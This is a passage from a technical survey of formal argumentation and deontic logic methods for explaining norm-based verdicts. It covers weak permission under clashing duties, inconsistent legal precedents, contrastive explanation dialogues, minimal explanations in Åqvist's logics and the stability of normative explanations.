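A driver who has to choose between two tied rules might ask why overtaking is not obligatory. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues leave this kind of question to future work. They note that a consequence can fail to be obligatory either because the norms are meant to permit something else or because the norms conflict. The difference matters to the driver because either choice is safe if the norms leave it open, but if two rules contradict each other and nobody has settled the matter, a driver who follows one could still face a fine for breaking the other.

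The states of the arguments for the full situation help tell these cases apart. If the states differ, some norms clash, though not necessarily about the consequence in question. Suppose one order puts an officer on duty, another of equal rank puts the officer off duty, and a lower-ranked norm requires anyone on duty to wear a uniform. One best sub-base then requires the uniform and the other implies nothing about it, so the states are + and n. The uniform is not obligatory because the two orders clash over whether the officer is on duty.

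If every state is n, the norms leave the question open, but the hierarchy doesn't show whether anyone intended this, because its formulas can require *r* or ¬r but can't express a permission. Suppose there is no general ban, and a legislator wants to exempt ambulance drivers from the duty to overtake obstructed cars. They would have to narrow the rule's condition to "the other car appears obstructed and you are not driving an ambulance". For an ambulance driver, the result is the same as if nobody had thought about ambulances.

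### Weak permission when duties clash

In *Deontic Argumentation*, Governatori and Rotolo (2025) study what is permitted when duties conflict. If one norm requires an action, another forbids it and neither prevails, then neither duty holds. Since there is then no contrary duty, both the action and its omission should be weakly permitted. This matters in court because someone who claims that a defendant had a duty to act must establish that duty, while the defendant may need to show only that not acting was weakly permitted.

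In the workshop version of the paper, Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the problem with the Sea Watch 3, which a non-governmental organisation ran as a migrant rescue ship in the Mediterranean. In 2019 the Italian government banned it from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone. But maritime law requires a ship near a vessel in distress to help. In their account, a ship that is permitted not to help must, under the same law, alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Suppose that the Sea Watch 3 finds migrants in distress there, alerts the authorities and stays. If the clash between the ban and the duty to help creates a weak permission not to help, the ship has broken the requirement to keep clear, which otherwise doesn't apply to it.

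To represent weak permissions, Governatori and Rotolo add a default argument for every action and every omission, which concludes that it is weakly permitted. Any argument for the contrary duty attacks this default argument, which never attacks back. In the ship's case, the arguments for the two duties also attack each other:

- The argument for "must help" attacks "must not help" and "may refrain".
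- The argument for "must not help" attacks "must help" and "may help".

Each of these arguments has an attacker, and no unattacked argument defends any of them, so the grounded extension contains none of them. It correctly leaves out both duties, but also both weak permissions. The grounded extension treats the duties as undecided, and an undecided argument can still keep out the arguments it attacks. Weak permission requires that failure to establish a duty count as the duty's defeat.

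The same problem occurs with *stable* extensions, which are conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. One of the two stable extensions here contains "must help" and "may help", and the other contains "must not help" and "may refrain". A cautious reasoner accepts only what appears in both, so it accepts neither permission. Governatori and Rotolo prove that this problem arises whenever two norms impose contrary duties and the conditions of both hold.

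Their alternative builds a set of accepted arguments and a set of rejected arguments in rounds:

- An argument for a duty is rejected if another argument attacks it and all the attacker's premises are accepted. It doesn't matter whether the attacker itself survives.
- An argument for a weak permission is accepted once all the arguments for the contrary duty are rejected.

The premises of both duties are facts about the ship's position and the vessel in distress, so the two duties eliminate each other in the same round. Both weak permissions then enter the accepted set. Other norms can use these permissions as premises, so the ship acquires a duty to keep clear.

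The printed definition needs one restriction, because it also accepts any argument whose premises are accepted and whose attackers have all been rejected. This clause would accept both duties one round after rejecting them, although Governatori and Rotolo set out to prove that no argument can be both accepted and rejected. In their worked example, they use the clause only for attacks on a weak permission, which avoids the contradiction.

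Whether a clash should create new duties is debatable. Governatori and Rotolo note that legal reasoning supports both letting doubt about one norm spread to whatever depends on it, as the grounded extension does, and stopping the doubt where it arises, as their new semantics does. The two approaches are generally incompatible. In the real dispute, an Italian court decided that maritime law prevailed over the decree, though scholars of maritime law disagreed about the proper course of action. Under the court's ranking, the duty to help stands, so the captain has neither permission to refrain nor a duty to keep clear. A system that had used the new semantics before the ruling would have instructed the captain to leave.

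The framework has a clear advantage over a constraint hierarchy for explanations because it can distinguish three reasons why an action is not obligatory. A norm may explicitly permit omitting the action, there may be no argument for a duty to perform it, or a contrary argument may have eliminated the argument for that duty. A user could get a different explanation in each case.

### Precedents that contradict each other

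Courts also face unranked conflicts when earlier judgments support opposite outcomes. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025) note in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* that real collections of precedents are often inconsistent. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025) extend the DSA-framework to such collections in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*.

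John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon developed the *reason model* to describe how precedents bind later courts. In this model, a case consists of factors, an outcome and a reason for the outcome. Each factor favours either the plaintiff or the defendant, and the reason is a set of factors that favour the winner. By deciding the case, the court ranks this reason above all the loser's factors in the case. Later courts must not contradict that ranking.

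If a court may only make decisions that keep the precedents consistent, it cannot decide anything once the precedents contradict one another. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* develops a solution that Horty suggested, in which a court may make any decision that creates no *new* inconsistency. An inconsistency is a pair of reasons that different precedents rank in opposite orders.

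The example that Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh use concerns fiscal domicile, which determines where a person owes tax. There are two precedents:

| Precedent | Plaintiff's factors | Defendant's factors | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | short, house | job | plaintiff | short |
| c₂ | short | job, bank | defendant | job |

The court in c₁ ranked "short" above "job", and the court in c₂ ranked "job" above "short". Suppose a new case has the factors "short", "house" and "job". Deciding for the defendant because of "job" would rank "job" above "short" and "house" together. But under c₁ the pair outranks "job", since adding a factor to a winning reason makes it at least as strong. The factor "house" was absent from c₂, so c₂ does not rank "job" above the pair. Deciding for the defendant would therefore create a new inconsistency, so the court must decide for the plaintiff.

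If the new case has only the factors *short* and *job*, the court may decide either way. The precedents already conflict on how these two factors compare, so neither decision adds a new inconsistency.

Canavotto proves that exactly one of three things is always true: the court must decide for the plaintiff, it must decide for the defendant, or it may choose. To find out which, a program could compare every possible reason for one side with every possible reason for the other, but 20 factors already give more than a million pairs. Canavotto also proves a shortcut whose cost depends on the number of precedents instead. It amounts to asking which precedents *cover* the new case. A precedent covers it if the winning reason is present again and the new case has no factors for the losing side that the precedent lacked. Then:

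- The court must decide for a side if at least one precedent for that side covers the case and none for the other side does.
- The court may choose if precedents for both sides cover the case, or if no precedent does.

If the case has the factors "short", "house" and "job", c₁ covers it but c₂ does not, because "house" is an extra factor against the defendant. If the case has only "short" and "job", both precedents cover it.

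### Three trees about fiscal domicile

An argument in the extended framework consists of some of the new case's factors, a *maximal conclusive sub-base* and the side that wins. A sub-base, or set of precedents, is conclusive if it forces a decision on those factors, and it is maximal if adding any other precedents would leave the court free to choose. The conditions for attack are the same as for DS-arguments, with the winning side in place of the derivation state. There is no neutral state, so if no set of precedents forces a decision on some factors, there is no argument for them.

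When the factors are short, house and job, the arguments form three separate trees:

1. short (plaintiff) ← short, job (defendant) ← short, house, job (plaintiff)
2. short, house (plaintiff)
3. job (defendant) ← short, job (plaintiff)

An explanation in this framework is an admissible tree whose root attacks no other argument. Trees 1 and 2 qualify, so there are two explanations of why the court must decide for the plaintiff. In tree 3, the proponent cannot answer the objection, so there is no explanation for a decision in the defendant's favor.

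Trees 1 and 3 contain opposite arguments for "short" and "job", one based on c₂ and the other on c₁, so a court that knew only these two factors could have chosen either side. Once "house" is added, c₂ no longer covers the case and the court must decide for the plaintiff. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh therefore overstate the effect of "house" when they conclude from tree 1 that it is the main reason for the outcome because adding it reverses the decision from the defendant to the plaintiff.

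Their diagram also mistakenly assigns only c₁ to the final argument in tree 1, and from this they infer that an implicit hierarchy among precedents emerges as the court learns more facts. But c₁ and c₂ together already force a decision for the plaintiff on short, house and job, so the maximal sub-base should contain both. The court does not have to drop either precedent, and the supposed hierarchy disappears. With this correction, the attacker in tree 1 also has a larger sub-base than its target, which they say cannot happen.

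### An explanation without an obligation

The 2024 framework sometimes produces explanations for verdicts that don't hold. The 2025 paper claims to rule this out for precedents. Its third theorem states that a court must decide for a side if and only if there is an explanation for that side and none for the other.

One can test this with a single precedent, c₁, and a new case with the factors "short" and "bank". Under Canavotto's rule, the court may decide either way. Deciding for the plaintiff would rank "short" above "bank", and deciding for the defendant would do the reverse. Neither ranking contradicts c₁, because c₁ had no bank factor.

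Next, one finds the arguments by going through the four subsets of the new case's factors:

| Known factors | Does c₁ cover them? | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| none | no, the winning reason is missing | none |
| short | yes | for the plaintiff |
| bank | no, the winning reason is missing | none |
| short, bank | no, "bank" is a new factor for the defendant | none |

The only argument is the one from "short", which attacks nothing and has no attackers. It is a finite admissible tree by itself, so it counts as an explanation for the plaintiff, and there is none for the defendant. According to the theorem, the court must decide for the plaintiff, but the court is in fact free to choose. The explanation also leaves out "bank", the only factor favouring the defendant.

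The mistake is in the proof of the second theorem, on which the third depends. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues correctly observe that if there are any accepted arguments, one of them is unattacked. They then wrongly infer that some argument for the same side uses all the factors. In the test case, the unattacked argument uses only "short", and no argument uses both factors. The 2024 framework always has at least one argument for the full situation, though that argument may be neutral. The 2025 version has no neutral state, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

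Their definitions also include a clause for situations where every factor favours the same side. Read literally, it forces a decision for the defendant when "bank" is the only known factor. This adds an argument for the defendant that nothing attacks, so the counterexample no longer works.

This reading closes the gap completely. Suppose all the accepted arguments favour the plaintiff. If the case has any factors for the defendant, the clause provides an argument from those factors alone, and an accepted argument for the plaintiff must attack it. That attacking argument already covers everything in the defendant's favour. Adding the plaintiff's remaining factors cannot weaken it, so there is also an argument that uses all the factors. If there are no factors for the defendant, the clause settles the full case directly. But the fiscal-domicile example does not follow this reading, because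 "house" would then have its own argument and there would be a fourth tree.

The paper's first theorem gives a sound test with or without the clause. The court must decide for a side exactly when at least one argument uses all the factors and every such argument favours that side. This is the same safeguard as for tied norms, with the added requirement that such an argument exists. The court is free to choose if two such arguments favour opposite sides, because the precedents then contradict each other, as they do for short and job. It is also free to choose if no argument uses all the factors, because no precedent then covers the case, as with short and bank.

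The paper leaves open how to explain such a free choice to the parties, but it suggests two possibilities. One is to give each side its own explanation. With the current definition this fails for "short" and "job", because each explanation has to start from an argument that attacks nothing. The only such arguments are "short" for the plaintiff and "job" for the defendant, and each loses to an argument that uses both factors. Neither side would get an explanation, although each has a precedent in its favour.

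Alternatively, the two arguments for short and job could attack each other, which would at least make the contradiction visible. But each could then defend itself against the other, and the dispute would go on forever, as in the Nixon diamond.

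## Dialogues that answer "why this duty, despite that one?"

The dispute trees for overridden norms start from what the norms imply before anyone considers the facts, but a person who asks for an explanation usually starts from a duty they thought they had. The stranded driver wants to know why overtaking is forbidden *despite* the obstruction rule. Philosophers call such questions contrastive.

van Berkel and Straßer build a dialogue around such questions. A system issues a command, and the user asks why it holds despite a second duty. Nobody assumes at the outset that the second duty follows from the norms, or that it conflicts with the command. The dialogue has to establish both.

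### Facts, norms and constraints

The dialogues use Input/Output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre developed. A norm in this logic is a pair (φ, ψ), read as "given φ, ψ is obligatory". Input facts trigger the norms whose conditions they meet, and those norms output obligations. In the version that van Berkel and Straßer use, an obligation can trigger further norms. Unlike the formulas in a constraint hierarchy, these norms can be applied only from φ to ψ.

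The third ingredient is a set of constraints with which the obligations must be consistent. If they are not, the logic identifies maximal sets of norms, which produce consistent obligations but would no longer do so if any other norm were added.

A classic puzzle, Chisholm's scenario, shows what the constraints do. Three norms apply to Billie:

- Billie ought to help her neighbours: (⊤, *h*), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds.
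- If she helps, she ought to tell them she is coming: (*h*, *t*).
- If she does not help, she ought not to tell them she is coming: (¬*h*, ¬*t*).

Billie does not go. The three norms together now oblige Billie both to tell and not to tell. Any two of them are consistent, so there are three maximal consistent sets, which differ on whether Billie must tell.

To find what Billie ought to do given that she is staying at home, we add ¬*h* as a constraint. The duty to help is inconsistent with this constraint, so the only maximal set contains the two conditional norms. Only the second is triggered, so Billie ought not to say she is coming.

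### Two kinds of argument

A maximal set shows which norms survived, but not why the others had to go. The *Deontic Argumentation Calculus* (DAC), from van Berkel and Strasser's *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation* (2022), makes those reasons explicit. It is a set of rules for deriving arguments, each with its reasons on the left of an arrow and its conclusion on the right. There are two basic kinds:

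- fact φ, norm (φ, ψ) ⇒ ψ is obligatory
- fact φ, constraint ¬ψ ⇒ norm (φ, ψ) is inapplicable

The second kind comes from the first in two steps. First, the fact and the norm produce the obligation ψ, which contradicts the constraint ¬ψ, so the fact, the norm and the constraint cannot all be kept. Second, if one keeps the fact and the constraint, the norm must be dropped, and it moves to the right of the arrow as inapplicable.

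An argument of the second kind attacks every argument that uses the norm in question. DAC has no other attacks, so two arguments with opposite conclusions never attack each other directly. The 2022 paper justifies this design on the grounds that an attack on a conclusion does not show what is wrong with the reasons for it. In DAC, the attacking argument identifies the norm that was overridden, while the framework of Fungwacharakorn and colleagues requires comparing two sub-bases to find it.

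These are the main arguments in Billie's case:

| | Reasons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | She is not helping; "if not helping, don't tell" | She ought not to tell |
| *b* | Obligations must be consistent with her not helping | The duty to help is inapplicable |
| *c* | The duty to help | She ought to help |
| *d* | The duty to help; "if helping, tell" | She ought to tell |
| *e* | She is not helping; the duty to help; "if helping, tell" | "If not helping, don't tell" is inapplicable |
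| *f* | She is not helping; the duty to help; "if not helping, don't tell" | "If helping, tell" is inapplicable |
| *g* | She is not helping; both conditional norms | The duty to help is inapplicable |

Argument *b* uses no norms, so nothing can attack it. It attacks *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*, which all rely on the duty to help.

### Two results that make dialogue possible

The 2022 paper proves that the maximal sets of norms correspond exactly to the stable extensions of the DAC arguments. But stable extensions are poorly suited to dialogue, because each one classifies every argument in the framework as accepted or rejected, including arguments about matters the user never raised. Van Berkel and Straßer solve this problem with two results.

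In DAC frameworks, the stable extensions are the same as the preferred ones. An admissible dispute tree is enough to show that an argument belongs to a preferred extension, so a program can defend one obligation without settling all the others.

The second result is about the grounded extension, which contains exactly the arguments that all stable extensions share. Its construction always finishes at the second step, which adds the arguments that the unattacked ones defend. So the system can answer each objection to an argument in the grounded extension with a single reply that no argument attacks. A dispute tree for such an argument never needs more than three levels, however many norms there are.

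This shortcut depends on an extension of DAC in which facts and constraints can make several norms *jointly* inapplicable. *Defeasible Normative Reasoning* (Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) describes this extension with the example of Wilma, who has registered for two conferences and so has a duty to attend each. She then learns that they are on the same day, far apart. Each duty is applicable on its own, but the facts and the constraint rule out applying both.

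Wilma has also promised her supervisor to attend at least one of the conferences. An objection to the promise that relied on both attendance duties would fail, because those duties cannot both apply. The grounded extension therefore contains the duty to attend at least one conference, but neither the duty to attend the first nor the duty to attend the second.

### The rules of the dialogue

After the command and the question, the system gives an argument for the command and asks the user to support the second duty, the *counter-claim*. From then on every move is an argument, and the dialogue divides into four branches:

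| Branch | Who argues for it | What they try to show |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the system | An argument for the command survives every objection. |
| Contrast | the user | There is an argument for the counter-claim, and it is incompatible with the system's argument. |
| Counter-claim | the system | An attack on the user's argument survives every objection. |
| Coherence | the user | The system's own arguments are incompatible with one another. |

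The system wins the claim or counter-claim branch if every line of argument in it ends with a move by the system. A dialogue is *successful* if the system wins both branches and the user establishes the contrast but cannot show that the system is incoherent. It is *semi-successful* if the system wins the claim branch but the user cannot show that the two duties conflict. Any other dialogue is *unsuccessful*.

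The middle category covers questions based on a mistaken contrast. Wilma might ask why she has to attend at least one conference despite a duty to apply for funding. The system can defend the duty to attend, but Wilma cannot show that it conflicts with the duty to apply, because she can do both. The contrast branch thus guards against the false overrides that Olson and colleagues found.

As in a dispute tree, the user may raise every objection, and the system may give only one reply to each. The dialogue continues until no moves are left, so it also needs a rule against endless repetition. van Berkel and Straßer offer two versions:

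- In a *preferred* dialogue, the user may not repeat an argument within a line.
- In a *grounded* dialogue, the system may not repeat one.

In a dispute like the Nixon diamond, a preferred dialogue lets the system win and a grounded dialogue lets the user win. Winning a preferred dialogue therefore shows that an obligation is defensible, while winning a grounded dialogue shows that it holds on every defensible view. Van Berkel and Straßer prove that whenever an argument belongs to an extension of the relevant kind, the system can win the branch that defends it.

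### Billie asks why

Suppose the system tells Billie that she ought not to say she is coming, and she asks why, despite her duty to say so.

The system supports its claim by arguing that Billie is not helping and that people who don't help shouldn't say they are coming (*a*). Billie objects that she ought to help, and that if she helps she ought to tell, so the norm against telling cannot apply (*e*). The system answers that she is not going, so the duty to help cannot serve as a reason here (*b*), and Billie has no reply.

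Billie puts forward *d*, the argument that she ought to tell, to establish the contrast. She then points out that the norms used in *a* and *d* contradict each other, given that she is not helping. The system attacks *d* with *b*, and again nothing can attack *b*. The system has used only *a* and *b*, which are compatible, so the dialogue is successful.

The system could also have taken a longer route by answering *e* with *g*, which rejects the duty to help because of the two conditional norms. Billie could then have attacked *g* with *f*, and the system would have needed *b* to defeat *f*. Because the grounded extension is complete at the second step, a direct reply such as *b* exists, and a program can look for it first.

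The system cannot defend the opposite answer. Suppose it tells Billie to say she is coming, and she asks why she should, despite her duty not to. The system supports its claim with *d*, Billie attacks *d* with *b*, and the system cannot answer. She then supports her counter-claim with *a*. The system attacks *a* with *e*, and she defeats *e* with *b*. These are the same exchanges as before with the players swapped, and the system loses both.

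This failure is conclusive, because Billie can only acquire a duty to tell through the duty to help, and *b* rules that out.

### What the extra branches add

Billie's claim branch, *a* ← *e* ← *b*, is an ordinary dispute tree. It is finite and admissible, so it already proves that *a* is in the grounded extension. The duty to tell, which prompted her question, appears in it only as part of an objection. In the other branches, she can state that duty as an argument of her own and get an answer to it.

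In a grounded dialogue, the counter-claim branches add to the explanation but not to the proof. If the claim holds in every stable extension and the user's argument is incompatible with it, then no stable extension contains the user's argument. Its norms must be inconsistent with the constraints, so an argument from facts and constraints alone attacks it. A system that can win the claim branch can therefore always win the counter-claim branch without contradicting itself.

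In a preferred dialogue, the coherence branch can detect answers that conflict with each other. Suppose Wilma has registered for three conferences on the same day. The system tells her to attend the first, and she asks why, despite her duty to attend the second. The system defends the first conference, then dismisses the second because attending it would clash with the third. Each answer is defensible alone, but together they commit Wilma to both the first conference and the third. Two separate dispute trees would not reveal this conflict.

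That dialogue is unsuccessful, but there is a successful one in which the system dismisses the second conference because of the first. One unsuccessful dialogue, like one lost dispute tree, does not show that the command has no explanation.

### Conflicts the model cannot settle

The model has no priority ordering over norms, which matters a great deal in the overtaking case. If the road rules are written as pairs and the facts include both the obstruction and the danger zone, there are two maximal sets. One contains the obstruction rule, and the other contains the danger-zone rule and the general ban.

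In a preferred dialogue, the system can then explain equally well why the driver must not overtake despite the obstruction and why the driver must overtake despite the danger zone. In a grounded dialogue, it can explain neither. Neither kind of dialogue satisfactorily answers the driver's original question, because the correct answer is that one rule outranks the other.

Whoever writes the rules could avoid this by narrowing the obstruction rule to cars outside danger zones. But then the driver has no argument for overtaking, and the dialogue is only semi-successful. The driver learns why overtaking is forbidden, but not that danger zones are an exception to the rule they had in mind.

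Corporal O'Reilly's three orders lead to a similar result. The 2022 paper discusses unranked norms with the same structure and notes that a common alternative would apply the first norm because nothing challenges it directly. Under that alternative, O'Reilly would turn the heat on. DAC also allows the argument that the window orders make the heating order inapplicable. Without ranks, any one of the three orders could be set aside.

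The dialogues also don't identify the type of conflict. In argument *b*, Billie's duty to help is described as "inapplicable", a word that would also describe a norm cancelled by an exception. But her duty is only overshadowed, and after the dialogue she could think that staying at home was fine.

### A dialogue game for plans that break norms

An earlier model does include preferences. *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2016) uses a dialogue to explain why a software agent chose a plan that violated a norm or missed a goal. Each missed goal and each violated norm provides an argument against the plan. The plan is justified if it belongs to at least one preferred extension, in which case every such argument has an answer. If the preferences don't determine which justified plans are best, the best are those that achieve the most goals,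 with ties broken in favor of those that violate the fewest norms.

In their example, an agent wants to go on strike, submit a report and obtain a certificate. Submitting the report requires going to the office, which a striker cannot do. Using company funding creates a duty to attend a meeting, and taking a theory test creates a duty to attend an interview that can clash with the meeting. The agent prefers to fulfill the interview duty.

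One of the two best plans achieves the strike and the certificate but skips the meeting. The user asks why the plan doesn't include the report, and the answer is that the plan includes the strike, which conflicts with the report. The user then asks why the plan violates the duty to attend the meeting, and the answer is that it fulfils the duty to attend the interview, which conflicts with the meeting.

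Neither answer fully explains the agent's choice. The agent could reverse the first answer to defend the other best plan, which includes the report and omits the strike. The second answer depends on the preference for the interview but doesn't mention it. So even a model that uses preferences can leave them out of its explanations, as the dispute trees for ranked norms do.

### Five challenges and later work

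van Berkel and Straßer list five challenges for future dialogues:

1. **Types of conflict.** An explanation should distinguish an exception ("no parking, unless you are medical personnel") from a contrary-to-duty norm ("don't be late, but if you are, by no more than ten minutes").
2. **The user's understanding.** The system should find out what the user knows and keep track of what they have accepted. The two may start with different, incomplete information.
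3. **Mistaken contrasts.** If two duties are compatible, the system should demonstrate this and let the user withdraw or replace the question.
4. **Priorities and permissions.** Both complicate reinstatement, since permissions generally don't reinstate obligations. van Berkel and Straßer's own opening example, about permission to pass on the left, needs a permissive norm that the model does not yet have.
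5. **Reasoning from cases.** Ethical and legal arguments often start from earlier cases instead of general norms, and require balancing reasons.

Work published in 2026 addresses parts of this list. Neufeld and van Berkel's *Normative Narrator* gives contrastive explanations for agents that learn by trial and error, covering contrary-to-duty norms and ordered values. For the fifth challenge, Luca Redondi's *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* proposes a calculus that derives arguments from precedents. Existing legal models determine whether precedents force a decision, but Redondi treats an ethical precedent as support for a presumption that other arguments can defeat. The *Publications* list of LoDEx, a research project on deontic explanation, also includes Redondi's 2025 abstract on a dialogue game for case-based reasoning in bioethics.

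A more basic problem is that a program has to be able to find every objection the rules let the user raise. Earlier work assumed that the relevant arguments were already available. Searching for them directly with DAC's rules is difficult because one rule, which chains arguments together, makes the search space infinite. *Proof-Search for Normative and Doxastic Reasoning and Its Use in Logical Argumentation* (van Berkel and Sabatini, 2026) gives an argument-checking method that always terminates.

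The method removes norms from an argument one at a time. For each norm, it checks that the remaining reasons establish the norm's condition and that the norm's consequence helps establish the conclusion. In Billie's argument *d*, after removing "if helping, tell", the method checks whether the duty to help establishes *h* and whether the conclusion *t* follows once *t* is available. When no norms remain, only ordinary logical inferences are left to check.

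The same method works for objections. To test whether a set of reasons makes a norm inapplicable, a program adds the norm to the set and checks whether the resulting obligations contradict the constraints. For the logic used in the dialogues, the program can also determine whether an obligation is defensible by checking whether the norms in the argument produce obligations consistent with one another and with the constraints.

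## Explanations that list norms, facts or derivation steps

Dispute trees and dialogues explain a verdict by answering objections to it. Other methods give only the support for the verdict, which can be the norms and facts that entail it, the facts that guarantee it whatever else is learned, or the steps a program took to reach it.

### The least that entails the verdict

*Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* (Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, 2025) defines explanations using a knowledge base of norms and facts. A set of these statements *minimally explains* a conclusion if it entails the conclusion and does not entail any other set from the knowledge base that also entails the conclusion. Suppose the knowledge base contains three Austrian traffic rules: drivers must use their lights in bad weather, they must use them in darkness, and they must pay a toll on federal highways. The first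 two rules minimally explain why drivers must use their lights when the weather is bad or it is dark. The definition excludes the toll rule because the conclusion follows without it. If a conclusion has several minimal explanations, the *complete* explanation joins them all with "or".

The norms are formulas in a family of logics named after Lennart Åqvist, which rank possible worlds from better to worse. "Given *A*, *B* is obligatory" is true if *B* holds in all the best worlds where *A* holds.

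The main example comes from European data-protection law:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them, as it agreed with the customer.

The company has processed some data unlawfully. It should therefore erase them, and the explanation should be rule 2 together with the unlawful processing.

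Åqvist's logics do not provide this explanation. The example has the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle about Billie and raises similar problems. In these logics, a duty to erase does not follow from rule 2 and the bare fact of unlawful processing. It does follow if the unlawful processing is *settled*, meaning true in every possible world, but a duty to keep the data also follows from rules 1 and 3. This is a contradiction in two of the three logics that Ciabattoni and her co-authors consider, so everything follows from it. In the third, every unconditional duty follows. The duty to erase then has a spurious explanation that leaves out rule 2 and uses only the duty to process data lawfully and the settled fact that the company did not.

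Their solution is a new operator for a duty that arises from a particular fact. The fact must be true but could have been false, and it must be possible both to fulfil the duty and to violate it. The explanation for erasing the data then consists of rule 2, the unlawful processing and the statements that these possibilities exist. A second definition, of *deliberative* obligation, covers what someone deciding how to act ought to do now. It drops a duty once its outcome is decided or a more specific norm permits the opposite. Before any unlawful processing, the company has deliberative duties to process the data lawfully and to keep them. Afterwards, its only deliberative duty is to erase them.

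The broken rule stays in the knowledge base, and the framework can also explain the violation, which it represents as a norm whose condition holds but whose requirement is not met. The company can therefore learn both that it must erase the data and that it broke rule 1. The dispute tree for the white fence and the dialogue with Billie both leave out the violation.

### The fact that makes the difference

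In van Berkel and Straßer's dialogues, the user contrasts two duties. Ciabattoni and colleagues answer such questions with a contrast between two facts. Fact *C* rather than fact *D* explains why someone has a duty instead of a conflicting permission if three conditions hold:

- *C* is true and gives rise to the duty.
- Nobody can both fulfil the duty and use the permission.
- *D* would support the permission, but *D* either is not known to hold or is less specific than *C*.

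The same definition works with "duty" and "permission" swapped. For example, Austrian law bans motor vehicles longer than 12 metres from the road, but permits them if they exceed the limit by at most 500 millimetres because of aerodynamic devices. The difference-making fact for a lorry permitted under this exception is not merely that it is over the limit, but that it is over by at most 500 millimetres because of such devices.

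A difference-making fact need not appear in any norm. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Austria's complaint about a German plan to charge motorists for using highways while giving owners of German-registered vehicles a tax benefit of the same amount. In simplified form, the plan has two rules: highway users must pay, but those with German-registered cars need not. Neither rule mentions nationality. Ciabattoni and her co-authors add two statements about what is normal: most people with a German-registered car are German, and most people with a car registered elsewhere are not. Using an extended logic, they derive that German users normally need not pay and other users normally must. The difference-making fact is nationality, which matches the court's finding of indirect discrimination. An explanation that cited only the two rules would have mentioned registration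 but not nationality, which was the substance of Austria's complaint.

### Showing that a duty does not hold

Ciabattoni and her co-authors also object to basing explanations on argumentation because it gives normative concepts no truth-functional semantics, that is, no account of when a statement about a duty is true. It therefore cannot supply *counter-models*, which they consider often the best and sometimes the only way to show that an obligation does not hold.

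A counter-model is a possible arrangement of worlds in which all the norms are true but the supposed duty is not. Suppose a driver asks whether the two rules about lights also require lights on a clear day. In one possible ranking, worlds where the driver has no lights on in bad weather or darkness are worse than all others, and the others are equally good. Both rules are true in this ranking, but some of the best clear-day worlds have the lights off, so there is no duty to use them on a clear day. Koell (2025), in *SMT-Based Automated Reasoning for Åqvist's Deontic Logics*, uses a solver to check formulas in these logics automatically and to produce a minimal counter-model for each invalid one.

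One response is that norms cannot be true or false. Input/Output logic, which underlies van Berkel and Straßer's dialogues, deliberately gives conditional norms no truth value. On this view, the lack of truth conditions is not a defect, but the driver may still want to see why there is no duty.

Another response is to supply the missing semantics. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) constructs possible worlds from a set of rules and assigns to each world the propositions that are obligatory there. The construction is designed so that true obligations correspond to justified conclusions of the argumentation framework, which shows that argumentation and truth conditions are compatible. However, it requires that neither the rules nor their priorities form cycles, and it treats every justified conclusion as an obligation. One of the paper's rules leads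 from holding a credit licence to engaging in credit activities, so read literally, it would oblige anyone with a licence to lend.

For ranked norms, a counter-model is a simpler and better reply. The norms in a constraint hierarchy are ordinary propositional formulas, so a counter-model is an assignment of true or false to each variable. If a consequence is not obligatory, at least one best sub-base fails to imply it, and some assignment satisfies that sub-base and the facts while making the consequence false. For the stranded driver, the assignment "danger zone: true, obstructed: true, overtake: false" satisfies the surviving norms, the danger-zone rule and the general ban, and so shows that overtaking is not obligatory. But this assumes that the obstruction rule was the right one to drop, so it would not persuade a driver who disputes the ranking.

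### Explanations that survive new facts

A newly discovered fact can invalidate a minimal explanation. It can also invalidate an admissible dispute tree, because the tree answers only the objections that the known facts support. In an earlier paper also titled *Stable Normative Explanations*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022) look for explanations that still hold when more facts are discovered.

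Given a set of rules, with priorities between some of them, but no facts, a *normative case* for a conclusion is a consistent set of facts from which the rules establish that conclusion. It may contain only facts that no rule could establish or refute. The case is *stable* if the conclusion still follows after adding any further facts consistent with the case. The facts may include duties and permissions imported from elsewhere, such as a constitution. This allows a weaker kind of stability, in which further duties and permissions cannot overturn the conclusion but other facts may.

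Di Florio and her co-authors rebuild this idea in argumentation, using rules about credit:

- Nobody may engage in credit activities.
- People with a credit licence may, and so may people who act for a licensed principal.
- People with a ban may not, and insolvency leads to a ban.

The two exceptions outrank the general prohibition, and the rule about bans outranks both exceptions. A licence explains why someone is allowed to lend, but this explanation is unstable because the lender may turn out to be insolvent. Insolvency is a stable explanation for why someone is not allowed to lend, since no further fact in the rules can lift the ban.

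The 2022 version of the example lists the licence as a stable explanation, but this does not follow from its rules. Under these rules, someone who fails to pay what they owe is insolvent and therefore banned, and the rule that permits licence holders to lend has no priority over the ban. Adding the unpaid debt thus removes the permission.

Stability matters most in adversarial proceedings, where the other side will look for a fact that overturns the verdict. Governatori and colleagues describe an Australian act that lets people withhold information about a *spent* conviction, one old enough to disregard under certain conditions. Someone who checked only those conditions could wrongly conclude that the information can be withheld, because a later exclusion in the act covers bodies that other laws require or permit to vet people who work with children. Stability also matters when there is no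 opponent, for example when a business wants to be sure it has met every requirement for serving alcohol.

But stability is hard to check. A program can compute every conclusion from a fixed set of facts in polynomial time, but Governatori and colleagues show that deciding whether a case is stable is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One combination of further facts is enough to prove that a case is unstable, and a program can check it quickly, but it may have to rule out every combination to prove that the case is stable. Twenty open yes-or-no questions, each of which could be answered yes, answered no or left unanswered, give about 3.5 billion combinations.

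The program also has to test more than the situation in which everything is true. The road rules forbid overtaking when there are no facts and when the car is both obstructed and in a danger zone, but they require it when the car is only obstructed. Governatori and colleagues conclude that a system cannot in general question a user until their legal status is certain, unless it has additional heuristics for choosing what to ask.

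### A taxi in a hurricane

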